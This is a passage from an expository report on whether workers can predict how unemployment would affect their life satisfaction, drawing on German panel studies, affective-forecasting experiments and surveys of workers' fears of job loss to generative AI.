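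In George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's economic theory of identity, people sort themselves into social categories and feel worse when they break the rules of their own category. The rule for people of working age is to have a job. The theory implies that unemployed people should feel better when they retire, while people who retire from a job should feel about the same, since they follow the rules both before and after.

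The working-paper version, *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011), uses data from the German panel for 1984 to 2009 on 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring and about 2,100 who had retired from a job. All were 50 or older and said they didn't intend to work again. Many of the unemployed probably couldn't choose when to retire, because German rules required people on means-tested benefits to draw a pension as soon as they qualified.

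Average life satisfaction among unemployed people rose from 6.12 in their last interview before retirement to 6.47 in their first one after it. Among people who retired from a job, it barely changed, from 7.17 to 7.16. Of the formerly unemployed, 43% rated their lives higher after retiring than before, 30% the same and 27% lower.

Extra money can't explain much of the rise. The household incomes of the unemployed, adjusted for household size, rose by 6.2% on average. Using Winkelmann and Winkelmann's coefficient for men, that increase would add less than 0.02 points, and even if income mattered six times as much, it would add less than 0.1. After Hetschko and colleagues controlled for changes in income, health and living with a partner, men in their first spell of unemployment still gained 0.35 points, and men who had been unemployed before gained 0.28. Women who had been unemployed before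 gained 0.36. Women in their first spell gained only 0.05, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a gain as large as the men's.

A 2019 study that Hetschko and colleagues cite in their 2021 review found the same pattern in several other European countries. It also found no significant gain at retirement among homemakers, who have no paid job but don't consider themselves unemployed. If a pension made everyone without a job happier, homemakers should have gained too.

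### How much the norm explains

In the 2011 version of their paper, Hetschko and colleagues argued that the norm to work was "solely responsible" for the lasting loss of wellbeing from unemployment. They reasoned that unemployed people who retired returned to the level of satisfaction they had reported when they last had a job, even though retirement did not restore their routine or their colleagues.

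Their own follow-up, *Looking Back in Anger?* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014), undermines this. It found that people whose only unemployment came just before retirement were still less satisfied as pensioners than they had been in work. The 2021 review puts this drop at about half a point in the first year of retirement, shrinking after that. These people may regret how their careers ended, which would still be a matter of identity, but the drop could also be a lasting effect of something else they lost. The evidence supports only the more cautious claim, in a summary of Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb's retirement study, that loss of identity explains the non-pecuniary loss "at least to some extent".

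Retirement changes the norm, but it also ends any job search, with its applications and rejections. In an article for VoxEU, Hetschko and colleagues estimated that a typical long-term unemployed man gained about 0.3 points on retiring, but nearly 0.7 if he had been looking for work. The estimate of the extra gain for job-seekers is imprecise, but it suggests that searching is a burden. Relief from searching can't be the whole explanation, since men who weren't looking gained too.

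Fryer's account could also explain part of the result. A state pension lasts for life, while an unemployed person's benefits depend on rules, deadlines and officials, so two people with the same monthly income can have very different control over their future. Hetschko and colleagues reply that people this close to retirement already knew roughly what pension they would get, so their prospects hardly changed on the day they retired. This reply is reasonable for income but less reasonable for control, because retiring also freed them from dealing with the benefit office.

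Other studies measure the norm in different ways and find effects in the same direction. In Switzerland, the gap in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed people was smaller where fewer voters had supported cuts to unemployment benefits. Hetschko and colleagues take low support for cuts as a sign of a weaker norm. IZA World of Labor found that unemployment went with a larger drop in life satisfaction among Germans who thought a successful career was important than among those who didn't. Unemployed people in both groups also felt happy less often than employed people, but this difference was no larger among those who valued a career. Some of the harm of unemployment must therefore come from something other than the norm.

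This evidence suggests that the norm accounts for part of the harm to men, and probably to many women, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for how much. The retirees' gain of 0.3 points is about a third of the one-point loss German men suffer when they become unemployed. The comparison is rough because the retirees were older and had been out of work for years. Retirement also gave them a respectable way out of the labour market, which a 45-year-old claims handler doesn't have.

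### Forecasting from pay alone

Suppose a man expects to lose 40% of his household income along with his job and considers only the lost income. If he judges its effect correctly, Winkelmann and Winkelmann's figures imply that he will predict a fall of about 0.1 points, while the average fall for men is nearly 1.2. A woman would also predict about 0.1, while the average for women is above 0.4. Knabe and Rätzel's correction for saving raises these predictions, but only to about a third of the loss for men and just over 40% for women.

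Workers could also predict roughly the right total for the wrong reason. A worker who greatly exaggerates how much a smaller income would hurt her might predict a fall of a full point. She would then expect to feel better once a severance payment or a partner's extra shifts had replaced the money, and would probably be disappointed. She would also predict the same fall for a 62-year-old colleague who lost the same job and pay, although he might well feel better as soon as he could call himself retired.

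## How well do people predict their own feelings?

A worker might understand that she would lose more than her pay if she lost her job, but still misjudge how bad she would feel or for how long. Psychologists have mostly tested these predictions with other events, such as breakups, elections, exam results and football matches.

To test how well people predict their own feelings, researchers usually ask them to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general some time afterwards. Once the event has happened, the researchers ask how happy people are in general, usually without mentioning the event. The forecasts and later reports may come from the same people or from two different groups.

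Comparing one group's predictions with another group's experience is quicker than following the same people over time, but riskier. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked students who had never been through a breakup how happy they would be two months after one. They predicted an average of 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had broken up with someone in the past two months averaged 5.4, about the same as students who had never been through a breakup. But some of the recent breakups were presumably the students' own choice, while the forecasters may have pictured a partner leaving them.

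### The tenure study

Gilbert and colleagues then studied forecasts about being denied tenure, a permanent university post. American universities employ assistant professors for several years before deciding whether to give them tenure. Those who are denied it normally have to leave, so this is one of the few forecasting studies about losing a job.

Gilbert and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 97 assistant professors of liberal arts at the University of Texas at Austin who had not yet come up for tenure, and 33 completed it. These 33 predicted how happy they would be at various times over the next ten years if they got tenure and if they didn't. The actual happiness ratings came from different people, whose tenure cases the college had decided between 1984 and 1994. Responses came from 47 of the 92 who had got tenure and 20 of the 31 who hadn't.

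The table gives average happiness on the same 1 to 7 scale.

| Outcome | Years 1–5, forecast | Years 1–5, actual | Years 6–10, forecast | Years 6–10, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Didn't get tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The forecasters expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years. The actual difference was about 0.5, which could be due to chance. Their forecasts for years six to ten were close to the actual averages, so they expected to recover from failing to get tenure, but more slowly than people seem to have recovered.

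This evidence is weak. The figure of 4.71 comes from only seven people. Gilbert and colleagues found that it differed from the forecast with a p-value of .04. But their test assumes that ratings vary equally in both groups, and the seven people's ratings varied more. Without that assumption, the same averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about .14, which is not usually considered significant.

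The people who failed to get tenure may also have been unusual. As Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge, those who most dreaded failure may have worked hardest to avoid it, so those who failed may have cared less. The unhappiest may have been less willing to return a questionnaire. The results also don't separate people who had found another job from people who hadn't, which matters a great deal when applying the results to unemployment.

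Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. Gilbert and colleagues questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas and reached 25 of them by phone a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had expected their happiness to fall from 5.0 to 4.1, but it was 5.3. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) ran two studies that compared different people and one that followed the same people, and also found that people were generally inaccurate in predicting how they would feel after starting or ending a relationship. No known repeat of the tenure study follows the same academics from forecast to outcome.

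### Why forecasts miss

One proposed cause is focalism, the tendency to think about a single event and forget everything else that will be going on. If the claims handler is asked about life after redundancy, she is more likely to picture an empty weekday morning than her sister's wedding or a broken boiler, though these would also affect how she felt. Wilson and Gilbert describe an experiment in which football fans predicted that a match result would affect their happiness less if they had first thought carefully about what else they would be doing in the days after the match.

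Focalism can also lead people to concentrate on the wrong parts of an event. In one study, students about to be randomly assigned to university dormitories expected a good or bad dormitory to make a large difference to their happiness. A year later, those in good and bad dormitories were almost equally happy. This is stronger evidence than the tenure study because students' own choices didn't determine which dormitory they got. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review by a wellbeing research organisation, adds that the students' forecasts depended too much on the buildings, which differed a lot, and too little on the social life, which differed less. When asked directly, the same students said that social life mattered more.

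A second cause applies mainly to bad events. People rationalise disappointments, excuse their failures and come to like what they can't change. Gilbert and colleagues call these defences the "psychological immune system", and the failure to foresee their effect "immune neglect". For example, before the election Richards's supporters rated her opponent, George W. Bush, at 2.9 out of 7 as a future governor, and they expected to think the same a month later if he won. A month after he won, they rated him at 3.6, though he hadn't yet taken office.

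In another of their experiments, people failed to get a desirable job. Ten minutes later, they were less upset if a single capricious interviewer had rejected them than if a whole panel had, presumably because one person's opinion is easier to dismiss. People forecasting their reactions didn't expect this difference. The experiment is good evidence that people overlook their own defences, but the experience of a staged rejection ten minutes earlier is very different from that of a year without work.

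Projection bias can make forecasts wrong in either direction. Wilson and Gilbert give the example of shoppers who have just eaten and underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. A worker who has just lost her job may assume that unemployment will always feel as it does now, which makes her forecast too pessimistic if she would get used to it. A worker with a secure job may find it hard to imagine months of worrying about money, and so make a forecast that is too optimistic.

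Gilbert and colleagues list other possible causes. People may imagine a different event from the one that happens, which is easy with something as vague as "losing my job". They may be wrong about what makes people happy. They may exaggerate how bad something will be, to prepare themselves for it or to push themselves to prevent it. Or they may start from how they would feel on the first day and adjust too little for the passage of time. These causes can all operate together, and most field studies can't separate them.

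### Why people don't learn

Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010) argue in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* that people often don't notice their forecasting mistakes because they misremember what they predicted. This may keep adults from becoming better forecasters, even with plenty of experience of disappointment.

Three days before the 2005 Super Bowl, Meyvis and colleagues asked students how happy they would be five days after the game if their team lost. The 19 fans of the losing Philadelphia Eagles who cared about the result predicted an average of 3.95 out of 7, but their actual happiness averaged 4.89. When asked to recall their forecast, they gave an average of 4.47, which made their error look like 0.42 points instead of 0.94.

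Meyvis and colleagues found the same pattern among 73 supporters of John McCain, who lost the 2008 presidential election to Barack Obama. On a scale from 1 to 9, they had predicted that their happiness about an Obama victory would be 1.89. A week after the election, they rated it at 2.73 and remembered having predicted 2.44. Some recalled their forecast before saying how they felt, so a wish to be consistent with an answer they had just given can't explain the result.

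In further experiments with a purchase and with sweets, people who remembered their forecasts more accurately adjusted their next ones more. Reminding people of their forecasts also helped them learn. These experiments are better evidence that false memories hinder learning than the Super Bowl and election studies, which show only that the memories are false.

People can also overlook a forecasting error because they misremember how they felt. Meyvis and colleagues cite research on supporters of George W. Bush and Al Gore, who overestimated how much the 2000 election would affect their happiness and later remembered feeling much as they had predicted. Even people who remember an experience correctly may fail to apply it to a slightly different one. Job loss is especially hard to learn from because many workers go through it rarely or never, and somebody who lost a job at 25 may learn little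 about losing one at 50.

### How much of the error comes from the question?

*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argues that part of the apparent bias may come from how researchers word their questions. Suppose a researcher asks a woman to imagine that her candidate has lost an election, then asks how happy she will be in general. She may take this to mean how happy she will feel when she thinks about the loss. If he asks after the election how happy she is in general, without mentioning the result, her two answers will differ even if she predicted her feelings about the election perfectly.

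Before the 2008 election, Levine and colleagues surveyed 394 students who preferred either Obama or McCain. They asked half of them how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and the other half how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording made almost no difference. Among McCain's supporters, the average ratings were 3.0 and 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 9.

One to three days after the election, how accurate McCain supporters' predictions appeared depended heavily on the question's wording. They were much happier in general than they had predicted, but about as unhappy about the result as predicted. In a separate study, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had understood the general question about a future election. They found that 75% or 81%, depending on which descriptions the students had to choose between, thought it was about their feelings towards the election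 result.

An experiment with exam grades tested whether clearer questions would reduce the error. Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, those asked only the usual question about general happiness predicted 4.4 out of 9 and later reported 6.4. Those who first answered separate questions about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood predicted 5.4 and reported 6.0. The extra questions cut the average error by about two-thirds.

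Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. When people reported their general feelings after a delay, their forecasts were too extreme by 0.80 standard deviations. The error was 0.37 standard deviations when they reported their feelings about the event itself after a delay, and close to zero when they reported them immediately.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis left out many studies that contradicted it, classified studies badly, miscoded some and mixed conditions meant to have opposite effects. They also thought there were other explanations for the experiments' results. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues defended their choices and reported how the corrections would change the results. Wilson and Gilbert's figures for feelings about the event itself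 were 0.53 after a delay and as much as 0.50 immediately, so on their reading people overestimate those feelings too. With these changes, the error was still largest for general feelings after a delay.

One of Wilson and Gilbert's objections was that focalism might explain why students misread the general question, since people who expect an election to matter a lot may assume that any question is about it. Levine and colleagues found that students who rated the election as more important were not significantly more likely to misread the question, but with only about 100 students, they could have missed a modest link.

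They also repeated an experiment from *Immune Neglect* in which people read about a child's death. Forecasters who had seen only a summary predicted that they would feel bad at a level of 4.9 on a 9-point scale. People who read the whole article averaged 4.3 straight afterwards, which was not reliably different from the forecast. The average was 3.4 among people who answered two questions about how well written the article was before rating their feelings, and 2.9 among people who watched a neutral two-minute video first. This supports both Levine and colleagues' view that people can predict how strongly they will react and Wilson and Gilbert's view that people don't realise how soon the feeling will fade.

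Meyvis and colleagues' study of McCain supporters is evidence against the more optimistic view. The supporters predicted their feelings about the result itself, as Levine and colleagues recommend, and still overestimated how unhappy they would be. They were mostly older than the students and answered a week after the election, while the students answered within three days. People may be good at predicting how they will feel in the first few days after an event, but worse at predicting how they will feel later.

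The two sides agree that people tend to overestimate how much an event will change their overall happiness, and for job loss that is the more important forecast. The claims handler may be right that she will feel awful whenever she thinks about the day she was let go. But to decide how much to save or what help she would need, she also has to know how she would feel the rest of the time. A survey should ask about each separately, or many workers will predict how they would feel when thinking about the job loss when they are asked about their overall happiness.

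### Wrong about the level, right about the order?

Forecasts can be badly wrong on average and still show who will suffer most. Suppose three workers predict that they will rate their lives at 2, 3 and 4 after losing their jobs, and the actual ratings are 5, 6 and 7. Each forecast is 3 points too low, but the order is right. The order is enough for deciding which workers to offer counselling first, but setting compensation requires accurate levels.

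Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data from earlier forecasting research with this distinction in mind and concluded that people's forecasts are less inaccurate than the literature suggests, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* Levine and colleagues report Mathieu and Gosling's main result as an average correlation of .28 between predicted and actual feelings across 16 studies. The tenure study couldn't contribute to such an estimate, which requires a forecast and an outcome from the same person.

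A correlation of .28 between predicted and actual feelings is weak. If both follow a bell curve, about 59% of the people in the gloomier half of the forecasts will end up in the unhappier half, compared with 50% by chance. Some of that 9-point advantage may not reflect insight into the event, since people who are usually cheerful tend to give high ratings both times.

Levine and colleagues found a much higher correlation, .89, between students' predicted and reported feelings about Obama's victory. But this figure combines his supporters with McCain's, and knowing which candidate each student preferred would be enough to rank most of them roughly correctly by how they felt. The correlation for feelings about exam grades was only .31.

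People's forecasts may be poor at showing who will feel worse than others, partly because people don't allow for their own temperament. Tomlinson and colleagues found that people who were anxious about close relationships predicted about as much happiness from starting one as other people did, but were less happy once they were in one. If the same is true of job loss, workers who are prone to worry may not realise that they would find it harder than their colleagues.

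### From football matches to unemployment

Most forecasting experiments are about events like football games, so they are a poor guide to how workers will feel if they remain unemployed. Five days after the Eagles lose the Super Bowl, a fan has the same home, job and friends as before, and only has to start thinking about something else to feel better. An unemployed worker still has less money and no job to go to, and each application or rejection reminds her of it.

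People also overestimate the effects of some lasting conditions. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study in which kidney patients on dialysis rated their mood at 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, almost the same as healthy people's 0.8. Healthy people predicted that their mood would be −0.4 if they were on dialysis. That study compared different people, but another followed the same patients through a kidney transplant. They expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 within a year, but it rose by 15.

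But people adapt to some lasting conditions better than others. The same review cites evidence that they adapt more to paraplegia than to depression, although most people expect the opposite. It suggests that many physical disabilities don't need constant attention, while a mood disorder is often on a person's mind. Unemployment may be closer to depression in this respect, particularly for someone who is looking for work.

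Hope may also make it harder to adapt. In one study in the review, people with an ostomy, a surgical diversion of the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, were less satisfied with their lives if it was reversible than if it was permanent. The review suggests that people come to terms more easily with what they can't change. Unemployed people are supposed to treat joblessness as temporary, which may be one reason the long-term unemployed Germans described earlier became more satisfied when they retired.

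The measures differ too. Most of these experiments ask about general happiness. In the tenure study, those answers correlated closely with both life satisfaction and a measure of everyday feelings, so the study couldn't show whether people predict one better than the other. Unemployment, however, can lower life satisfaction more than daily mood.

The most important difference is how much people adapt. The usual forecasting mistake, called the impact bias, is to expect a feeling to last when it will fade. Among German men who stayed unemployed, life satisfaction showed no clear recovery over the first few years, so a man who expected joblessness to hurt as much in the third year as in the first would have been about right. If he had found a good job after six months, the same forecast would have been far too pessimistic. The impact bias is therefore more likely among workers who soon find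 comparable work than among those who remain unemployed.

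## What did newly unemployed people predict, and what happened to them?

The best record of how newly unemployed people expected to feel comes from the German panel, whose interviewers asked people from 1991 to 2004 how satisfied they expected to be with their lives in five years. People who became unemployed answered this question at their next interview, and many were still in the panel five years later.

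Odermatt and Stutzer compared these forecasts with what happened. They studied the first time each person under 60 registered as unemployed during the panel. Their sample had about 3,200 people at the first interview after the job loss and about 1,700 in the sixth year. They kept people in the analysis after they found work, so a new job counts towards recovery. On average, the newly unemployed were too pessimistic by about a fifth of a point on the 0 to 10 scale.

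### How much of the recovery people foresaw

Some people habitually expect more from the future than they get. To allow for this, Odermatt and Stutzer compared each person's forecasts and life satisfaction with that person's own levels of each more than three years before becoming unemployed. They also controlled for age, calendar year, region, family circumstances and household income. Because they controlled for income, their figures exclude any part of the loss or recovery that came through current household income.

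The table shows how much unemployment lowered people's life satisfaction at each interview, and how much it lowered the life satisfaction they predicted for five years later. The last two columns cover only people who became unemployed because their workplace closed.

| Time since becoming unemployed | All: life satisfaction | All: forecast | Plant closure: life satisfaction | Plant closure: forecast |
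|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.818 | −0.375 | −1.083 | −0.630 |
| 1–2 years | −0.457 | −0.299 | −0.635 | −0.401 |
| 2–3 years | −0.295 | −0.250 | −0.521 | −0.243 |
| 3–4 years | −0.219 | −0.273 | −0.241 | −0.282 |
| 4–5 years | −0.210 | −0.348 | −0.182 | −0.336 |
| 5–6 years | −0.161 | −0.368 | −0.136 | −0.328 |

The top row shows people's forecasts of their life satisfaction, and the bottom row shows their life satisfaction at the time they were forecasting. Becoming unemployed lowered people's forecasts by 0.375 points, but five years later their life satisfaction was down by only 0.161 points. The forecast error is −0.375 − (−0.161) = −0.214 points (95% confidence interval roughly −0.33 to −0.10).

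To express this as a share of the recovery, Odermatt and Stutzer adapt a model of projection bias by the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues. It treats a forecast as a weighted average of how people will feel and how they feel now:

forecast = (1 − α) × future wellbeing + α × present wellbeing

If α is 0, the forecast is correct. If α is 1, people expect to feel in five years exactly as they feel today. Subtracting future wellbeing from both sides gives the error, and rearranging gives α:

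error = α × (present wellbeing − future wellbeing)

α = (forecast − future wellbeing) / (present wellbeing − future wellbeing)

Among all the people who became unemployed, life satisfaction recovered by 0.657 points, and they failed to foresee about a third of that recovery. This unforeseen share is α = (−0.375 + 0.161) / (−0.818 + 0.161) = −0.214 / −0.657, or 0.326.

Here α covers both changes in how a worker reacts to her circumstances and her chance of finding work. In the longer equation near the start, α covered only the changes in her reactions, and her chance of finding work had a separate term. Someone who wrongly expects to stay jobless could therefore have the same α as someone who wrongly expects a new job to bring no relief.

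Newly unemployed people correctly predicted that they would feel better over time but wouldn't recover completely. Their main mistake was underestimating how quickly they would improve. By the third year, their average loss of wellbeing was already smaller than the loss they had predicted for the sixth.

Their pessimism also outlasted most of their unhappiness. Five to six years after people became unemployed, their life satisfaction was only 0.16 points below its earlier level, but their forecasts for the following five years were still 0.37 points lower than before. Projection bias can't easily explain this, because by then people had little unhappiness left to project. After losing one job, they may have expected to lose another, which would be a reasonable worry because much of the lasting harm falls on people who are unemployed repeatedly.

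### When the whole workplace closes

People who are becoming gloomier for some other reason may do worse at work and lose their jobs because of it. Their forecasts would then be too pessimistic, but unemployment wouldn't be the cause. Plant closures largely avoid this problem, since they rarely depend on one worker's mood. They are also the closest match in these data to displacement by AI, because the employer no longer needs the work.

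Odermatt and Stutzer identified 358 people who became unemployed through a plant closure, of whom 210 stayed in the sample for at least five years. Their forecasts of life satisfaction fell by 0.630 points, but their actual life satisfaction five years later was down by 0.136 points, an error of −0.494. This gives an α of −0.494 / −0.947, or 0.522, which means they failed to foresee about half of their recovery.

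People whose plants had closed made more than twice the error of unemployed people in general. Both groups expected to regain about 0.45 points from their low in the first year, but the people whose plants had closed fell further and then regained more, so their predictions were further off.

The size of the error is uncertain because the group is so small. The confidence interval runs from about −0.83 to −0.16 and overlaps the one for all unemployed people, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The sixth-year figure may also slightly overstate the recovery, because the average loss was larger again, at 0.28 points, among people interviewed later than that. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the pessimism of the newly unemployed comes only from gloomy people losing their jobs.

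### People who stayed unemployed

The panel survey had no question about the chance of having work in five years, so Odermatt and Stutzer looked separately at people whose circumstances hadn't improved. These people can't have been too pessimistic about their prospects, so if they still underestimated their future wellbeing, that would suggest they hadn't foreseen how much they would adapt.

People who remained widowed underestimated their later life satisfaction by 0.627 points, almost the same as the 0.634 for everyone who lost a spouse, so they had got used to the loss more than they expected. People who remained disabled were also too pessimistic, by 0.323 points.

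People who stayed jobless for five years, by contrast, had been too optimistic, though the error wasn't statistically significant. In earlier estimates from the same study, their forecasts fell by 0.35 points but their life satisfaction fell by 0.65, an error of +0.30 with a confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.8. The group had about 100 people in the first year and 70 in the sixth.

These people had forecast a loss of 0.35 points, almost the same as the 0.375 forecast by the newly unemployed in general, and they were about as unhappy at first. So they differed from people who would soon be back in work mainly in what happened afterwards.

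Their over-optimism doesn't prove that they misjudged anything, since even perfect forecasters in this group would look too optimistic. There is also little sign that they failed to foresee getting used to unemployment, since their life satisfaction recovered by only about 0.09 points. Because the formula for α divides by this small recovery, it gives a value of roughly −3, which is meaningless as a share.

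### Unexpected jobs or unexpected relief?

If people who stay jobless don't adapt, the pessimism in the full sample must come mostly from people who found work. As a rough calculation, suppose that five years after becoming unemployed, people without jobs are 0.65 points below their earlier life satisfaction and people back in work have fully recovered. The average loss of 0.161 points would then mean that about 25% are without jobs.

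There are three ways to get from these figures to the average forecast of −0.375.

- People may have expected joblessness to hurt as much in the sixth year as in the first, when the loss was 0.818 points. With a 25% chance of being jobless, they would predict a loss of 0.20. This accounts for only about a fifth of the error.
- They may have been too pessimistic about finding work. A forecast of −0.375 is what they would give if they put their chance of still being jobless at 58%.
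- They may have judged their chances correctly but expected unemployment to leave a scar. If they thought they would still be 0.28 points below their earlier level after returning to work, they would also forecast −0.375.

The calculation relies on a loss estimated from 70 people and ignores those who left the labour market. But it shows why the average error is weak evidence that people adapt to unemployment more than they expect. The participants may instead have found work they didn't expect to find, or felt better in it than they expected.

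Which of these is more likely depends on how well unemployed people judge their job prospects. Kassenboehmer and Schatz (2014), in *Re-employment Expectations and the Eye of Providence*, used another German panel question, which asks unemployed people how likely they are to start paid work within two years. They compared 1,665 answers from 1999 to 2009 with a statistical model's estimates for the same people. Those who had spent three to five years of their careers unemployed significantly underestimated their chances.

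This supports the idea that some people find jobs they didn't expect, but it probably applies to only a minority of the newly unemployed, because most wouldn't have had such a long history of unemployment. Kassenboehmer and Schatz also found that people who underestimated their chances of finding work were less likely to search actively and more likely to leave the labour force. Those who found work tended to accept lower wages and be less satisfied with their jobs. Some pessimistic forecasts may therefore help cause the outcome they predict, which would make them look more accurate than they were when people made them.

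If newly unemployed people are too hopeful about finding work, the third explanation becomes stronger, because they must have been even more mistaken about how they would feel once they had a job.

### Could the survey have produced the error?

Odermatt and Stutzer checked whether the error could come from who stayed in the panel or how people answered.

Dropout could make the forecasts look too gloomy if the people worst affected by unemployment correctly predicted a bad future and then stopped answering, because the later average would include only those who had coped better. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only people who had given both a forecast and a rating five years later. They also tried excluding people with no ratings from more than three years before unemployment, and comparing the unemployed with closely matched people who hadn't lost jobs. The forecasting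 error stayed similar in size and statistically significant each time. These checks covered unemployment in general, not the smaller group who lost jobs when plants closed.

People might also have started to use the scale differently, which would look like a recovery they had failed to foresee. Only a change after the first interview would matter, because people had already lost their jobs when they made the forecast. In some years, people in the panel also rated how satisfied they had been a year earlier. If their standards had shifted, these ratings should differ from the ones they gave at the time. For unemployment, the two ratings didn't differ significantly. This suggests that standards didn't shift, but faulty memory could have hidden a change.

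The order of the questions is harder to rule out as a cause. Interviewers always asked about present life satisfaction first, and people may have started from that answer and adjusted it too little. This isn't the whole explanation, because the same error doesn't follow every event that changes life satisfaction. People who had recently separated from a spouse were 0.6 points less satisfied than before, but they forecast no lasting loss and were right on average. Starting from the present may still explain part of the error among unemployed people. If they also think about the future that way outside surveys, it is a real cause of bad forecasts and not a flaw in the questionnaire.

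In five of the years, interviewers asked about changes in the family just before the satisfaction questions. This reminder made no significant difference to forecasts after family events, but that result is only weak evidence about forecasts after unemployment.

Finally, people may not tell an interviewer what they really expect. About a third of the questionnaires were filled in without an interviewer, and the error for unemployment was larger in this group, by a statistically significant amount. The pessimism therefore doesn't seem to come from a wish to give the right impression. Unemployed people may have hidden some of their pessimism from interviewers, though people who answer alone may differ in other ways.

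In an exploratory comparison from the same study, people who had been unemployed before tended to make smaller errors than people who were unemployed for the first time, which suggests that experience helps a little.

### Too much hope in East Germany

The same panel also contains a large forecasting error in the opposite direction. *How Well Do Individuals Predict Their Future Life Satisfaction* (Frijters, Haisken-DeNew and Shields, 2003) followed 2,725 working-age East Germans after the fall of the Berlin Wall and German reunification in 1990. It used the same question about life in five years.

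| Year of forecast | Expected in five years | Actual five years later | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.31 | 6.38 | +0.93 |
| 1992 | 6.97 | 6.33 | +0.64 |
| 1993 | 6.74 | 6.41 | +0.33 |
| 1994 | 6.58 | 6.55 | +0.03 |

In 1991, East Germans expected to be nearly a point more satisfied than they turned out to be. By 1994 the average error had almost disappeared, mostly because people lowered their expectations. West Germans were also too optimistic in 1991, but only by 0.29 points.

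Almost everybody in the East was over-optimistic in 1991. Younger and less educated people were more so, as were those who had moved to the West, but personal characteristics explained little of the error. Frijters and colleagues conclude that people forecast reasonably well in normal times but badly during major transitions.

That conclusion holds only for averages. The reported variances imply that a typical individual forecast from 1994 was still about two points out, although the average was almost exactly right. The correlation between forecast and outcome was about 0.37, up from 0.30 in 1991. Workers therefore couldn't have put much trust in their own forecasts, even though a policymaker could have relied on the average.

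Unemployed East Germans were as over-optimistic as everyone else in 1991. In 1994, their forecasts were about half a point more pessimistic, relative to what happened, than those of people with jobs. Frijters and colleagues point out that 1994 was a recession year and 1999 a boom year, so the unemployed may have had better luck than they could have foreseen. Having been fired in the past year made no significant difference, but the analysis accounted for whether people currently had a job, so this result doesn't test how job loss affects forecasts.

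The same kind of luck could affect the main unemployment result. Odermatt and Stutzer control for changes over time that affect everybody equally, but an unexpected hiring boom helps unemployed people most. Such a boom would make their forecasts look too pessimistic even if they had made good use of what they knew.

Widespread displacement by AI might resemble German reunification more than an ordinary layoff. Workers would then have little experience to draw on, and they could all be wrong in the same direction. Surveying more of them wouldn't remove a shared error, and the German evidence doesn't clearly show whether they would be too hopeful or too gloomy.

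### Forecasts made before the job was lost

The claims handler still has her job, so unlike the newly unemployed Germans, she would have to imagine losing it as well as recovering afterward.

Odermatt and Stutzer's estimates include the forecasts people made in the years before they became unemployed. These forecasts can be compared with the life satisfaction estimates for five years later.

| When people made the forecast | Effect on forecast | Effect on life satisfaction five years later | Forecast error |
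|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 years before unemployment | 0.00 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| 1–2 years before | −0.06 | −0.22 | +0.16 |
| Under 1 year before | −0.12 | −0.21 | +0.09 |
| Under 1 year after | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |

Two to three years before becoming unemployed, people did not foresee that their lives would get worse, and their predictions were too optimistic. The error shrank as unemployment approached, and in the final year it was small enough to be due to chance. After becoming unemployed, they were too pessimistic. This comparison is rough because the rows cover partly different people, and some people weren't employed before they became unemployed.

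The early optimism shows that people failed to see unemployment coming, not that they underestimated how it would feel.

An analysis of older workers has the same limitation. *Study Abolhassani & Alessie (2013)*, an entry in the World Database of Happiness, summarises forecasts by Germans aged 50 to 70 between 1994 and 2009. Of those who had a job when they made the forecast but were unemployed five years later, 27.6% were wrong by two points or more, compared with 16.0% of those who had a job at both times. Nobody had asked them how they would feel if they lost their jobs, so the errors reflect both the unexpected job loss and any misjudgment of its effects.

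No known study of job loss, from AI or any other cause, has asked employed people how satisfied they would be if they lost their jobs and then compared their answers with the later ratings of those who did. A panel survey could fill much of this gap by also asking workers each year how likely they are to lose their job and how satisfied they would be in five years if they lost it.

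## Can workers tell whether AI will take their job and how long they would be out of work?

On average, American workers put their chance of losing their jobs to generative AI within two years at 20%, according to Hartley and colleagues. Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. The average was 25% among people who used it at work and 18% among those who didn't.

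About 25,100 workers took part in the survey's six waves, from December 2024 to March 2026, but far fewer answered this question. The researchers didn't ask it in the first wave, and in the next four they asked only people who used AI at work. They added non-users in March 2026, so the figure for non-users comes from that wave alone.

That 18% average also poorly describes what most non-users believe, because most feel fairly safe while a large minority see a serious threat. More than half (53%) put their risk below 5%, so the rest must have averaged between 33% and 38%. Some of the high answers may come from people who said 50% because they had no idea.

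Workers in occupations where AI could do more of the work are more worried. Hartley and colleagues used a score based on how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help finish in half the time without loss of quality. The average answer was 21% among workers in high-scoring occupations and 16% among the others. Within the same broad occupation, workers who used AI for ten more hours a week gave answers about 3 percentage points higher.

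People who used AI for programming or designing technology also tended to be more fearful than people who used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that workers become afraid when they see AI do a central part of their job. If so, a claims handler who uses AI to edit her letters will worry less than one who has seen it settle a claim.

### Why surveys give such different answers

Workers sound calmer in other American surveys, including Gallup's, described in Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*; the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*; and a 2025 survey by SHRM, an association for human resources staff.

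| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
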